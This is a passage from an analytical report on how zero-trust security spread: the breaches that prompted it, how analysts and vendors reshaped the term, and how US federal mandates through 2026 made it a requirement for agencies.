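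Google's articles made the results of zero trust visible to other companies, which Rogers would expect to speed adoption. They also gave uncertain managers a successful firm to imitate. But copying the design did not give a company an accurate inventory. By 2019 Google was recommending its own cloud products to readers who wanted an easier start.

### The theft of US personnel records

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on US government employees, including background investigations for security clearances. Foreign attackers got in using login details from a contractor and could then move freely around the network. They stole personal information on 22.1 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Federal Times' *Cyber sprint increases use of two factor authentication* (2015) named the lack of a second login factor as one of the main reasons they succeeded. The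 House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from their inspector general.

On 12 June 2015, about a week after OPM announced the breach, the federal chief information officer, Tony Scott, began a 30-day "Cybersecurity Sprint". Agencies had to patch critical flaws, reduce the number of accounts with special privileges and expand strong authentication, according to a follow-up plan from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Federal News Network's *In Focus* reports that, in preliminary results, the share of civilian agency users with strong authentication rose from 42 to 72 percent, and the share among privileged users rose from 33 to nearly 75 percent. Even so, Defense Daily's *OMB Releases Cyber Sprint Results* reports that only 14 of 24 agencies met the authentication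 goals.

Strong authentication and fewer privileged accounts are both parts of zero trust, so the breach moved agencies in that direction. But OMB's October 2015 plan also strengthened the perimeter, even though officials had just seen an intruder move around inside a network. Benton Institute's *White House Issues Government-wide Cyber Action Plan* describes the extension of EINSTEIN to all agencies. This system watches email and network traffic and blocks some malicious activity.

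Zero trust entered the discussion through Congress. Staff of the House committee asked private-sector chief information officers how to prevent another such breach. According to OODA Loop's *In 2017, Agencies Should Expect Forced Cyber Disruption* (2016), these executives told them about the zero trust model from Forrester, a research firm. In September 2016 the committee's report urged agencies to shift their efforts towards zero trust, and Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, called on OMB to write guidelines.

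A House committee can recommend such a change but cannot order agencies to make it. The Republican majority's staff wrote the report, and Robinson (2016) noted in *The final word on the OPM breach?* that the committee's Democrats had rejected parts of it. Agencies faced no general requirement to adopt zero trust for more than four years afterward.

The breach also gave weaker support to zero trust than Chaffetz suggested. Internal barriers would probably have limited the theft, as he argued. But he also wrote that basic controls already required by the rules, together with quicker use of newer security tools, could have reduced or even prevented it. If the existing rules would have been enough, the obvious remedy was to enforce them. Officials could not have redesigned the government's networks in a 30-day sprint, but they could enforce the rules within weeks because agencies already had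 identity cards for strong authentication and could count how many people used them.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in Orion's updates. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, and thousands of customers installed them, including several US agencies. The intruders then went further into the systems of the victims that interested them. Investigators discovered the operation that December.

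Zero trust would not have stopped the malicious update from arriving, because customers had chosen the product, the update's signature was valid, and the server belonged to the organisation. A device check that gives higher scores for up-to-date software might even have rated a server with the malicious update above one without it.

Zero trust could have limited what the intruders did once their hidden code was on the Orion server. If the server had been able to contact only a short list of internet addresses, the code would have struggled to reach its operators. Narrow permissions would also have made it harder to move from that server to others. However, a monitoring program needs access to much of the network, so even least privilege would have left it with broad access. At some victims, the intruders also stole the keys used to sign login tokens and forged tokens. This undermines zero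 trust because the system relies on those tokens to decide whom to admit. Monitoring might reveal that a supposedly genuine user was behaving strangely, but the identity check alone would not.

In May 2021, five months after the discovery, President Biden signed an executive order that, among many other measures, told agencies to plan for zero trust. The proposal was much more readily available than it had been after the OPM breach. NIST had published its standard description in August 2020, so the order's drafters could refer to an official document instead of a research firm's model. Biden also had authority over the agencies.

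Officials also had incidents other than SolarWinds in mind. Attackers had exploited Microsoft's Exchange email software early in 2021, and days before Biden signed the order, ransomware had shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the eastern United States. People also drew different lessons from the same breach. In a post supporting the order, Google used SolarWinds and the Exchange attacks to criticise proprietary systems and limits on interoperability, a conclusion that suited its interests as a competitor of Microsoft. SolarWinds created a demand for action, but zero trust was not the only remedy people could draw from it.

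### The delay between breach and decision

| Breach | Discovered or announced | First decision on zero trust | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora | December 2009 | Google rethinks its perimeter, by 2011 | 12 to 24 months |
| OPM | June 2015 | House committee recommends zero trust, September 2016 | 15 months |
| SolarWinds | December 2020 | President orders agencies to plan for it, May 2021 | 5 months |

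The shorter delay after SolarWinds is weak evidence of progress, because the decisions were very different. Google committed to rebuilding its own systems, the House committee gave advice, and the president ordered agencies to make plans. It took far longer to get controls running. Most of Google's workflows were ready for BeyondCorp by December 2014, five years after Aurora, and some exceptions lasted more than a decade. Almost six years passed between the announcement of the OPM breach and the executive order.

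These cases probably also exaggerate how much breaches drive change. They are famous in the history of zero trust because decisions about zero trust followed them. Many other breaches may have led companies only to reset their passwords, and those would not appear in that history.

### Cloud services and remote work

Perhaps organisations would have left the perimeter model without any of these breaches, because their staff and data were moving outside company premises anyway. The Jericho Forum based its case for change on shifts in business in 2004. Google's articles of 2014 and 2019 gave similar reasons, and by then the shifts had gone much further. A company that rents its email and accounting software from a cloud provider no longer has those systems behind its own firewall, so it needs another way to decide who may use them, even if it has never been attacked.

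The pandemic then suddenly sent office workers home. In Nextgov's *Zero Trust Mythbusting* (2021), Dan Prieto of Google Cloud says that many organisations set up remote work in a hurry with security practices that could not handle the greater risk, and that zero trust could have curtailed many of the attacks that followed. The article is weak evidence because Google Cloud paid for it and sells zero trust products. Gambo and Almulhem link the pandemic to a surge in zero trust research, which does not show that adoption also rose.

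A company can support remote work without adopting zero trust by buying more VPN capacity, which extends the old perimeter to employees' homes. Google did something similar with the users who were hardest to move to BeyondCorp. Its privileged network existed only in its offices, so when these closed, many teams that had never moved turned to the VPN. But this allowed Google to remove their access to the privileged network and not restore it when they returned to the office, which it had not achieved in years of waiting for them to change their software.

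Cloud services and remote work seem to explain why companies adopted zero trust better than breaches do. They affected nearly every firm daily, while any one firm rarely has a serious breach. They also made the benefits of zero trust visible to managers, because staff could work anywhere without a VPN. But nobody appears to have surveyed adopters in a way that would separate these motives from the fear of a breach, and Google's changing story suggests that answers given years later would be unreliable.

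The timing suggests that breaches pushed the US government towards zero trust. Agencies adopted cloud services and mobile devices throughout the 2010s without any general requirement for zero trust, and the government introduced one within months of the SolarWinds breach. However, the pandemic had begun earlier in the same year as SolarWinds, and NIST had finished its zero trust document between the two, so their effects can't be separated cleanly. The closest comparison is the huge OPM breach, which occurred before the pandemic and before an official design for zero trust existed. The government responded to it by enforcing its existing rules and extending EINSTEIN.

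## How analysts and vendors changed what zero trust meant

The zero trust model that a House committee recommended to US agencies after the OPM breach came from John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester, which sells technology research and advice. He introduced it in September 2010. *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), published by ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, traces the term to his report, although Marsh had used the phrase in 1994. Kindervag meant a fairly specific network design. Over the next decade, other analysts and security vendors used the name for much more.

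### Kindervag's model

In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) built his case around Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings could see the passwords of the bureaus' clients, and a crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He programmed a laptop to download the reports automatically, and the thefts continued for two years after he left his job in 2000. The ring stole about 30,000 identities. The bureaus didn't notice the fraud until one of their clients, Ford's credit company, discovered it from its bills.

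Kindervag concluded that defenders should stop dividing network traffic into trusted and untrusted, because a packet, the small unit in which data crosses a network, is not proof of who sent it or why. He asked organisations to secure access to every resource regardless of location, to enforce least privilege, and to inspect and log all traffic, including traffic between their own machines. Inspection was the most distinctive demand. He told Dark Reading that it would show, for example, when an employee who rarely used a database suddenly downloaded all of it. The Cummings case supports this demand best, because the thieves had valid passwords and only the pattern of their requests looked wrong.

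Two months later, *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA* (Kindervag, 2010) proposed a new device called a segmentation gateway, which would combine a firewall, intrusion prevention, encryption and several other products in one fast machine at the centre of the network. Staff computers, web servers and payment-card databases would each have their own zone, and traffic between zones would have to pass through the gateway. If an administrator started a database server in the web servers' zone by mistake, nobody outside the zone could query it, because the gateway would let only web traffic in. The gateway would also copy all traffic to a separate zone, where analysis tools would search it for signs of trouble.

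Kindervag warned that nobody could simply buy a zero trust network and that some of the technology did not exist yet. In September he recommended two first steps, rethinking trust and including zero trust in future plans, both of which were free. But in November he also named five vendors with products "poised to function as segmentation gateways", including Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet. He urged readers to put zero trust requirements into every request for bids, because vendors would build what customers demanded. The Jericho Forum's founders had also expected vendors to respond to customer demand, but they had refused to promote anyone's products.

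### Where Kindervag and the Jericho Forum differed

Kindervag acknowledged in an endnote that zero trust built on the Jericho Forum's ideas, but he put the protection in a different place. The Forum wanted individual systems and data to protect themselves, and it ended its Commandments with the claim that "central protection is decreasing in effectiveness". Kindervag wanted a powerful device in the middle of the network. He thought watching traffic there was much easier than monitoring hundreds or thousands of applications separately.

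The two approaches conflict over encryption. In the Forum's ideal, a file stays encrypted wherever it goes, so no device along the way can read it. Kindervag also wanted encryption on internal connections, but a gateway can't inspect encrypted traffic without decrypting it, which makes the gateway an extremely valuable target. *The Evolution of Zero Trust Architecture (ZTA) from Concept to Implementation* (Nasiruzzaman, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger in later designs, where an attacker who takes over the component that decides on access can reach sensitive resources almost everywhere.

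Kindervag's version was easier to adopt. The Forum needed software makers to agree on protocols and business partners to authenticate each other's users, whereas a company could install a gateway on its own and start with one part of its network. It could also save money soon, because businesses that handle payment cards have to meet the card industry's security standard, and keeping card data in a separate zone can limit the assessment to that zone. Kindervag also expected many companies to replace their network equipment soon, and warned that the next opportunity after that might be five to ten years away.

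These practical advantages probably helped the model more than the argument about packets did. But gaining them meant giving up some of the Forum's original aim of letting companies share data safely with outsiders. A gateway protects a file while it is inside the company's zones but offers little help once an employee has sent the file to a supplier.

### Forrester and Gartner widen the model

In April 2013 Forrester recommended zero trust to the US government in *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), a response to NIST's request for advice on a voluntary cybersecurity framework. Forrester called the model both "proprietary" and vendor neutral, gave a vice-president of sales as its contact, and named the same five vendors as in 2010. It promised that any organisation could adopt zero trust easily, but repeated Kindervag's warning that some of the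 technology was not available. It also saw "no chance of violating Civil Liberties", although the model involved inspecting everyone's traffic and Kindervag had admitted to Dark Reading that users might resent this.

Weinberg and Cohen (2024), in *Zero Trust Implementation in the Emerging Technologies Era*, date reports of wider vendor uptake of the term to 2015. Cunningham, another Forrester analyst, wrote in *The Zero Trust eXtended (ZTX) Ecosystem* (2018) that by January 2018 buyers had come to associate zero trust mainly with dividing up networks and with next-generation firewalls, and considered this too narrow. The association was understandable, since Kindervag's design had a device much like a next-generation firewall at its centre.

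Cunningham's framework, ZTX, has seven components. Five are things to protect: data, networks, people, devices and workloads (applications and the systems they run on). The sixth, visibility and analytics, helps staff notice attacks, and the seventh, automation and orchestration, coordinates the tools. The framework gave data and devices their own components, which brought back some of the Jericho Forum's concerns. It also let sellers of encryption, login services and web filters present their products as part of zero trust.

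Forrester published a chart that sorted vendors by component and listed fourteen of them as zero trust "platforms". To qualify, a vendor needed market-leading capabilities in at least three components. "Market-leading" meant partly that Forrester's clients regularly shortlisted the vendor or asked about it. Three of the fourteen (LogRhythm, NetFort and Securonix) each appear under only two components. The chart may have left out some of their products, since Forrester called it a snapshot, but readers could not use it to check whether a vendor qualified.

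Gartner, a larger research firm, promoted a different name, continuous adaptive risk and trust assessment (CARTA). Its analyst Neil MacDonald introduced CARTA at the firm's 2017 security summit, where he told delegates to "embrace the grey" instead of sorting everything into good and bad, IT-Online reported. According to Gartner (2019), a key part of CARTA was to keep assessing risk and trust after granting access. For example, a system might admit an employee in the morning and ask her to log in again when she starts copying an unusual number of files.

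Gartner presented zero trust as only a first step towards CARTA. Zscaler, a security vendor, summarised MacDonald's reasoning in January 2019: people need some trust to work, but an organisation should establish it explicitly and then keep checking it. Gartner and Forrester differed less than the names of their frameworks suggested, because Kindervag had also asked organisations to watch what users did after admitting them. Forescout, another vendor, said the two firms' thinking was close and that its own product supported both frameworks.

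### Zero trust network access

Gartner soon used "zero trust" to name a product category. *Zero Trust Network Access Reviews and Ratings* defines zero trust network access (ZTNA) as products and services that create a boundary, based on identity and context, around a user and one or more applications. The applications are hidden from discovery, and a broker checks users' requests and connects them only to the applications they may use. Gartner's 2019 guide to this market forecast that 60 percent of enterprises would phase out most of their remote-access VPNs in favour of ZTNA by 2023.

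ZTNA improves on the VPN that let the intruder in the finance example reach the payroll system, but it is much narrower than zero trust. Gartner's definition covers users opening internally hosted applications. It does not cover a server requesting data from another server, or a file that a user has already downloaded. A company could replace its VPN with ZTNA and still leave its servers free to connect to one another.

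The technology was not entirely new either. Perimeter 81, a vendor included in the 2019 guide, described its product as a "Software-Defined Perimeter" service and quoted Gartner as treating this as another name for ZTNA. Zero trust had begun nine years earlier as a campaign against reliance on the perimeter, and the label now covered a service sold as a kind of perimeter. Gartner has since begun moving ZTNA into a broader category called security service edge, which combines several cloud-based security services.

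### NIST's demonstration project

NIST's 2020 description gave the US government a vendor-neutral definition of zero trust. It put a policy engine at the centre, where Kindervag had put a gateway, and did not specify which products agencies should buy. But agencies and companies also wanted to see working systems, and NIST needed vendors to build them.

For its practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST invited companies to contribute products and expertise at its cybersecurity centre in Maryland. Twenty-four took part, including Cisco, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. The final guide, published in June 2025, describes 19 example systems built from commercial products, with instructions for configuring them. NIST says that including a product does not mean endorsing it.

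The vendors gained publicity, and the examples inevitably show what their own products can do. The examples cannot show an agency whether a product from outside the project would have worked better, or how well the design would work with the agency's own twenty-year-old software. But NIST had published its definition before the vendors built anything, so they had to fit their products to it. Outsiders can also examine the published configurations, whereas a vendor's brochure usually gives them nothing concrete to check.

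### Signs of vendor capture

Vendors that redefine a security idea to suit their interests can also redefine what counts as adopting it, and they can do this without being dishonest. Weinberg and Cohen cite a forecast that the zero trust market will reach $60.7 billion by 2027. With that much money available, a company has good reason to describe its existing products as zero trust, and it may sincerely believe that they are.

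Vendor membership is weak evidence that vendors have captured a group. The Jericho Forum let vendor members stand for election from December 2008, but it had already written its Commandments, and in 2010 it published a list of "nasty" questions for customers to ask vendors. Three other signs of capture are more informative.

**The definition widened to fit existing products.** Zero trust grew from a gateway design to seven components in just over seven years, and an existing service was renamed ZTNA. Cunningham told buyers to reject any tool they could not map to his framework, but with seven components to choose from, few security products would fail that test. The wider definition also corrected an omission, because dividing up a network does little to protect data in the cloud. Reusing old products can be sensible too. Nasiruzzaman and colleagues argue that zero trust should coordinate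 existing firewalls and intrusion detection systems instead of replacing them.

*Converging Zero Trust and IoT Security* (Wehbe and Bobelin, 2026), a review of 68 academic and 36 industrial studies of connected devices such as cameras and sensors, also suggests that vendors did not fully control what zero trust meant. The academics mostly proposed changing devices to comply with zero trust principles, while the industrial writers concentrated on fitting devices into existing frameworks, guided by NIST's standards. That approach suits companies with products to sell, but NIST wrote the standards they followed.

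**Buying a product counts as adoption.** Cunningham saw this often enough to warn readers against buying one item and hoping that "things are now 'Zero trust'". Steenbrink's (2022) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, partly supervised by the consultancy Deloitte, found that heavy use of the buzzword made genuine zero trust designs hard to recognise. NIST's flexible definition allows this confusion, since a manager who needs to report progress can point to a purchase more easily than to a set of principles.

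But analysts warned against the mistake from the start, and some vendors also complained about the hype. Zscaler called zero trust the industry's "latest buzzword", and MacDonald, in *New to zero trust security?*, told security leaders to move past the hype and carry out two specific projects. The warnings suggest that the mistake was common, but we can't tell from them how many organisations made it.

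**Sellers pay for the surveys that measure progress.** There is less evidence for this sign. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Zero Trust Report* (2026), subtitled "Bridging the Execution Gap", carries the brand of HPE, which sells networking equipment. The branding shows a commercial interest but not that HPE influenced any findings. Still, vendors can use almost any result to sell their products, by telling readers that they are falling behind if adoption is high or that they need help if it is low.

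Vendors have more clearly influenced how the analysts' work reached buyers. Palo Alto Networks has hosted both of Kindervag's 2010 reports on its website and, according to the vendor Comodo, he later joined the company as a field chief technology officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job there influenced what he wrote in 2010. Digital Guardian offered his first report to readers who filled in a form, and Cisco did the same with Gartner's report on zero trust and CARTA, so managers who wanted to know what zero trust meant could easily become sales leads.

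Independent research might have balanced this material, but it largely neglected costs and benefits. In *Never trust, always verify* (2021), Buck, Olenberger and colleagues found that academics wrote mainly about zero trust's architecture and performance, while practitioners wrote about its advantages for organisations and how to migrate to it. Both groups neglected economic analysis and the effects on users. Five years later, Wehbe and Bobelin found that cost-benefit evaluation was still missing. This left buyers with few independent figures for checking vendors' claims. Vendors did not necessarily cause this gap, since academics were free to study costs and benefits but mostly did not.

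On this evidence, vendors took over much of the market's everyday use of the term but not its official definition. The official definition matters because the US government based its requirement on NIST's work rather than a vendor's catalogue.

### What the vendors contributed

Most organisations could not have built zero trust themselves. Even Google, which started BeyondCorp in 2011, took until 2017 to deploy it across its office network, with some exceptions, according to Nasiruzzaman and colleagues. A regional hospital can instead rent a service that checks users and devices before connecting them to an application. The vendor can spread the cost of building it over thousands of customers.

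Vendors and consultants also supplied advice that academics had not. Steenbrink had to rely mostly on material from outside academic journals because the journals contained so little about zero trust designs. The principles he found in white papers and on web pages described the finished system but included little about how to migrate to it, although a year earlier Buck and colleagues had found practitioners writing about migration.

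The name "zero trust" also helped. "Deperimeterisation" was hard to say and easy to mistake for a plan to scrap firewalls. Kindervag had to explain that "zero trust" did not mean employees were untrustworthy, but chief executives could remember the term. In Computerworld's *What is Zero Trust?* (2018), Cunningham said that 17 of every 20 calls he received were about zero trust and that chief executives were among those interested. The figure exaggerates general demand, because people who call a zero trust specialist are likely to ask about zero trust. Still, the Jericho Forum had struggled for years to get its ideas to senior managers. Its parent organisation, The Open Group, eventually adopted the more successful name for a standard called the Zero Trust Commandments, and it credits the Forum with the core ideas.

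Companies could not settle internal disagreements about who should have access to what by buying products. Steenbrink interviewed 18 scientists, vendors, advisers and project leaders, and most of them named cultural acceptance as the biggest challenge. They also found access rules difficult to write because departments had different interests. A vendor can sell a system that enforces a rule about customers' payment histories, but the sales and finance departments still have to agree on the rule.

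## How the United States made zero trust a requirement

Between 2021 and 2024, the White House and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made zero trust a binding requirement for federal agencies, with a deadline. A company whose departments disagree about access rules can leave the matter unsettled for years, but agencies have less freedom to do so because they answer to the president and to OMB, which reviews their budgets. The requirement is set out in several documents. Some bind agencies, while others describe good practice and gained force only when a binding document referred to them.

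### From a definition to an order

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in August 2020, was voluntary guidance. It defined zero trust and described several ways to stop an intruder in one application from moving to the next. Organisations could base access decisions mainly on identity, put software barriers around individual resources, or divide up the network.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds compromise. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), gave each agency head 60 days to develop a plan for zero trust. The plan had to include NIST's migration steps "as appropriate", identify the work that would improve security soonest, and set a schedule. This made NIST's voluntary description part of agencies' duties, although "as appropriate" left them plenty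 of discretion.

Biden was stricter about two components. Agencies had 180 days, until early November 2021, to adopt multi-factor login and to encrypt data in storage and in transit. Civilian agencies had to report their progress every 60 days until they finished, and any that missed the deadline had to explain why in writing. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, which helps explain how quickly this one followed the breach, but it also means a later president can change it just as quickly.

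In June 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their networks, issued a maturity model, a scale for rating how far an organisation has adopted a practice. A second version followed in April 2023, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The model has five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. In the 2023 version, each pillar has four stages (traditional, initial, advanced and optimal), so an agency can be advanced in identity and still traditional in data. Three further themes, visibility, automation and governance, apply to all the pillars. Together, the pillars and themes closely match the seven components that Cunningham had proposed at Forrester in 2018, with governance added. The similarity doesn't prove that CISA borrowed from Cunningham, but official guidance now included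 the wider version of zero trust that analysts had promoted.

The main requirements came in OMB's memorandum M-22-09. OMB published a draft in September 2021 and the final text on 26 January 2022, and gave agencies until 30 September 2024, the end of the fiscal year, to meet the requirements. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* web page (2022) describes the goal as a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity", so an agency could meet every requirement on time and still be at an early stage of adopting zero trust.

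Another OMB memo, M-24-14, gave the maturity model more force in July 2024. The memo, whose archive copy is titled *FY26 Cybersecurity Priorities Memo* (2024), gave agencies 120 days to submit updated plans. In these plans, agencies had to rate the current maturity of their most valuable and sensitive systems in each pillar and give the level they intended to reach by 30 September 2026. Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades* called the due date, 7 November 2024, a "pulse check" on the 2022 strategy.

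The Defense Department has a separate programme, with a strategy and a roadmap of capabilities adopted in 2022. Its components must complete 91 "target" activities by 30 September 2027, which gives them three years longer than the civilian agencies had. Auditors can use the list of activities to check progress, which is useful as long as they examine the systems as well as the paperwork.

### What M-22-09 asked for

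*Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (M-22-09; Young, 2022) follows CISA's five pillars. For identity, agencies had to manage staff accounts centrally, introduce login methods that resist phishing and consider at least one fact about the user's device before granting access. For devices, they needed a complete inventory and software that detects and responds to attacks on each machine. For networks, they had to encrypt internal web traffic and DNS requests (the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address) and plan how to split the network into isolated parts. For applications, they had to treat each one as if it were open to the internet, test it thoroughly and welcome reports of flaws from outsiders. For data, they had to start labelling sensitive documents, record attempts to read encrypted data in the cloud and keep better logs.

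On network traffic, OMB's position was much closer to that of the Jericho Forum, which had wanted to keep data encrypted, than to that of Kindervag, who had wanted to inspect all traffic. OMB neither required nor prohibited decryption for inspection, but it warned that inspection devices can themselves be weak points and advised agencies against keys that could decrypt traffic across a whole organisation. It expected inspection in everyday office networks to become "less practical and less valuable over time", though it saw a use for inspection around sensitive systems with few, predictable users. Agencies could still look for odd patterns in traffic without reading its contents.

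Data was the least developed of the five areas. OMB said the market for labelling data across an organisation was still maturing, and asked a working group to write a guide. Each agency had 120 days to draw up a first set of categories for sensitive documents. In OMB's modest example, an agency that writes its procurement documents on a standard template could use software to look for the template and detect when someone shares such a document too widely. The software should only report at first, so that staff could correct its mistakes before it began blocking anyone. Simmonds had put protecting the data itself in the last of his four phases in 2004, and the US government was still at the pilot stage eighteen years later.

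### Two requirements in practice

If the finance employee worked for a federal agency, logging in with a password and a code from her phone would not meet the requirements of M-22-09. An intruder can set up a fake login page that collects the password and code and passes them to the real site before the code expires. Software can automate this cheaply. OMB therefore told agencies to stop accepting text messages, phone calls, one-time codes and push notifications for routine staff logins. Agencies could instead use the government's chip-based identity cards, which most staff already carried, or Web Authentication, an open standard in which a device holds a separate cryptographic key for each site. The device uses the key only at the real site's address, so a fake page receives nothing it can pass on.

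To comply, an agency had to find every application that staff, contractors and partners log in to, and connect as many as possible to a central identity service. Users had to complete the strong login at the application, since a check only at the VPN gateway would leave everything behind it exposed. The agency then had to give cards or keys to people without them and switch off the old login methods. It also had to make account recovery harder, because an intruder could bypass the strong login by persuading the help desk that she had lost her card. For recovery, OMB suggested meeting the person or speaking to them by live video. If an agency could not feasibly modernise an old, highly privileged system, it could control access with temporary credentials, but OMB did not want this to become a general substitute for proper multi-factor login.

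The second, narrower requirement was that each agency let staff use at least one internal system fully over the public internet, without a VPN, by 26 January 2023. The system had to require a login and be rated "moderate" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which means that a compromise could do serious harm. Before opening the system, such as a program for approving travel expenses, the agency had to set up monitoring, defences against floods of traffic and an enforced access policy, and connect the system to its identity service. OMB suggested practising on a less sensitive system first.

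This requirement applies BeyondCorp's approach to a single application. An agency would find it hard to fake compliance, because an exposed system without working access checks would soon attract intruders. But an agency with hundreds of internal applications could open one and leave the rest on its old network. The login requirement covered nearly everything, but agencies could more easily claim to have met it than prove it.

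### What outsiders could check

The requirements differed greatly in how easily anyone outside the agency could verify them.

| Requirement | Who could check it, apart from the agency |
|---|---|
| Browsers open the agency's .gov sites only over encrypted connections | Anyone, from the lists built into browsers |
| Public sites with multi-factor login offer a phishing-resistant option | Anyone with an account |
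| The agency publishes a way to report security flaws | Anyone |
| The agency keeps a complete inventory of its devices | CISA, in part, through its monitoring programme |
| Devices encrypt their DNS requests | CISA, in part, because it runs the service that handles them |
| Staff use phishing-resistant login for every application | Auditors with access; otherwise the agency's word |
| Servers encrypt internal web traffic | Auditors with access; otherwise the agency's word |
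| Isolation keeps an intruder in one application from reaching others | Auditors with access; otherwise the agency's word |

The first row is informative because an outsider could learn something about an agency's internal network from a public list. According to Young, the main obstacle to putting .gov domains on the browsers' lists was that agencies ran internal sites under the same domains without encryption. Browsers would refuse to open those sites once the domain was on the list, so an agency had to fix them or lose access to them.

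OMB also arranged for CISA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, to scan for systems reachable from the internet and share the results, since an agency's own records might miss some. OMB could ask for any application's latest security assessment. CISA's monitoring programme was a central source of information on devices, and GAO found that the programme had generally met expectations for zero trust. But CISA had not finished important work on detecting attacks on individual machines and on tracking cloud systems.

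Most of these checks cover the edge of the network, whereas zero trust mainly deals with what happens inside it. Isolation and staff login do the most to limit an intruder, and outsiders depended largely on agencies' own reports about both. In September 2024, weeks before the deadline, the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said the 24 largest agencies were all "in the high 90 percent range" of expected progress. MeriTalk noted that she did not define the goals precisely. Without a precise definition, outsiders could not tell whether the percentage referred to applications, users or items in a plan.

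### Why a mandate was possible in 2022

The SolarWinds breach had made zero trust more urgent, and by 2022 OMB could cite NIST's official definition, which had not existed at the time of the OPM breach, and the Defense Department's reference architecture. Google had published a detailed account of a working system, and GSA had produced a buyer's guide to the contracts through which agencies could get zero trust products.

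Agencies had only weak working examples to follow. NIST had started its own demonstration project but didn't publish the final guide until June 2025, nine months after the deadline in M-22-09. Agencies had to rely mainly on Google's experience, and few had Google's engineers or its browser-based software. Officials can apparently issue a mandate without mature examples from similar organisations, as long as there is enough agreement for them to write down specific tasks. According to AFCEA's *Federal Zero Trust Policy Implementation*, Eric Mill, who helped to draft the memo, advised agencies to include "specific and very tangible" steps.

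Many of the tasks also extended older rules. Since 2015, OMB had required agencies to encrypt connections to their public websites, and M-22-09 applied the same rule to internal websites. Agencies already had to publish a policy for reporting security flaws. Asking agencies to do more of what they were already doing was easier for OMB than starting from principles.

Political attention also helped. Sean Connelly, who ran CISA's zero trust initiative before joining the vendor Zscaler, told MeriTalk that pressure from the top made the difference. He said the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his team raised the matter with senior officials in other departments. Connelly might think well of the programme because he worked on it, but his account fits Google's experience, where progress slowed once managers lost interest.

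### Missing money and penalties

OMB told agencies to find the money for 2022 and 2023 within their existing budgets, or to apply to sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for improving government systems. Its memo asked for budget estimates for the 2024 fiscal year, which began in October 2023, so agencies that waited for new money had at most a year to spend it before the deadline. Chris DeRusha, a former federal chief information security officer, put the 2024 request to Congress for zero trust at about $12 billion, which may differ from what Congress appropriated. The Technology Modernization Fund made substantial awards in 2022 to the Department of Education, GSA and OPM, but these three agencies are a small part of the government. Connelly thought that others would keep struggling until someone paid to replace their old systems.

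M-22-09 contains no penalty for missing the deadline. OMB had to approve each agency's plan and could raise the subject in budget talks, so agencies couldn't ignore it altogether. But withholding money from an agency with weak security would probably make its security worse. GAO can only make recommendations. It issued 40 to 17 agencies in November 2026, and Bracken (2026) reported in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* that four of the agencies neither agreed nor disagreed.

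The memo's task list encouraged agencies to treat planning as compliance. For ten of its 19 tasks, including phishing-resistant login for staff, encryption of internal traffic and isolation of applications, the timeline is only to include the task in the agency's implementation plan. The general deadline of September 2024 still applied to these tasks, but agencies first had to deliver a written plan, which Meyer and Rowan would expect organisations to do well. OMB may have relied on plans because it could not set one sensible date for replacing login systems at both a small commission and a department with hundreds of thousands of staff.

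### What remained in force in late 2026

President Trump kept most of the mandate. On 6 June 2025 he signed Executive Order 14306, which amended a separate cybersecurity order that Biden had issued that January. Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government, reports in its summary *Executive Order 14028* that the changes removed some reporting duties for software that the January order had introduced, but left the 2021 order's focus on zero trust in place. Carahsoft profits from zero trust purchases, so it has a reason to present the requirement as likely to last. Better evidence comes from *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (GAO, 2026), published on 18 November, in which GAO's auditors still measured 22 civilian agencies' plans against guidance from OMB and NIST. OMB does not appear to have withdrawn M-22-09.

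The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew several requirements related to the zero trust mandate. On 23 January 2026, its memo M-26-05 cancelled two Biden-era memos on the security of purchased software (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). Agencies no longer had to collect a standard declaration from each software producer that it followed secure practices. They could still use the declaration, and they still had to keep a full inventory of their software and hardware (*OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*).

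The change to logging affected zero trust more directly. M-22-09 had required agencies to follow a 2021 memo on keeping records of activity in their systems, and OMB cancelled that memo in May 2026. Its director, Russell Vought, wrote that storing vast amounts of data without clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). His claim about feasibility has support, since 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for the old memo's third level. In the replacement, OMB asks agencies to concentrate on monitoring events as they happen and investigating intrusions, and to keep logs searchable for six months. The replacement also includes a new maturity model, with deadlines of 120, 180 and 320 days for the first three levels. Writing a cheaper requirement after almost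 every agency missed the first may be good management, but an agency that had spent heavily to comply with the first would have reason to wait next time.

OMB also added an identity requirement on 31 August 2026. *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026) made the government's Login.gov service the standard way for the public to sign in to agency websites. The memo is mostly meant to make signing in more convenient, cut costs and reduce fraud. It leaves agencies responsible for their own staff's identities, so it adds little to zero trust inside the network.

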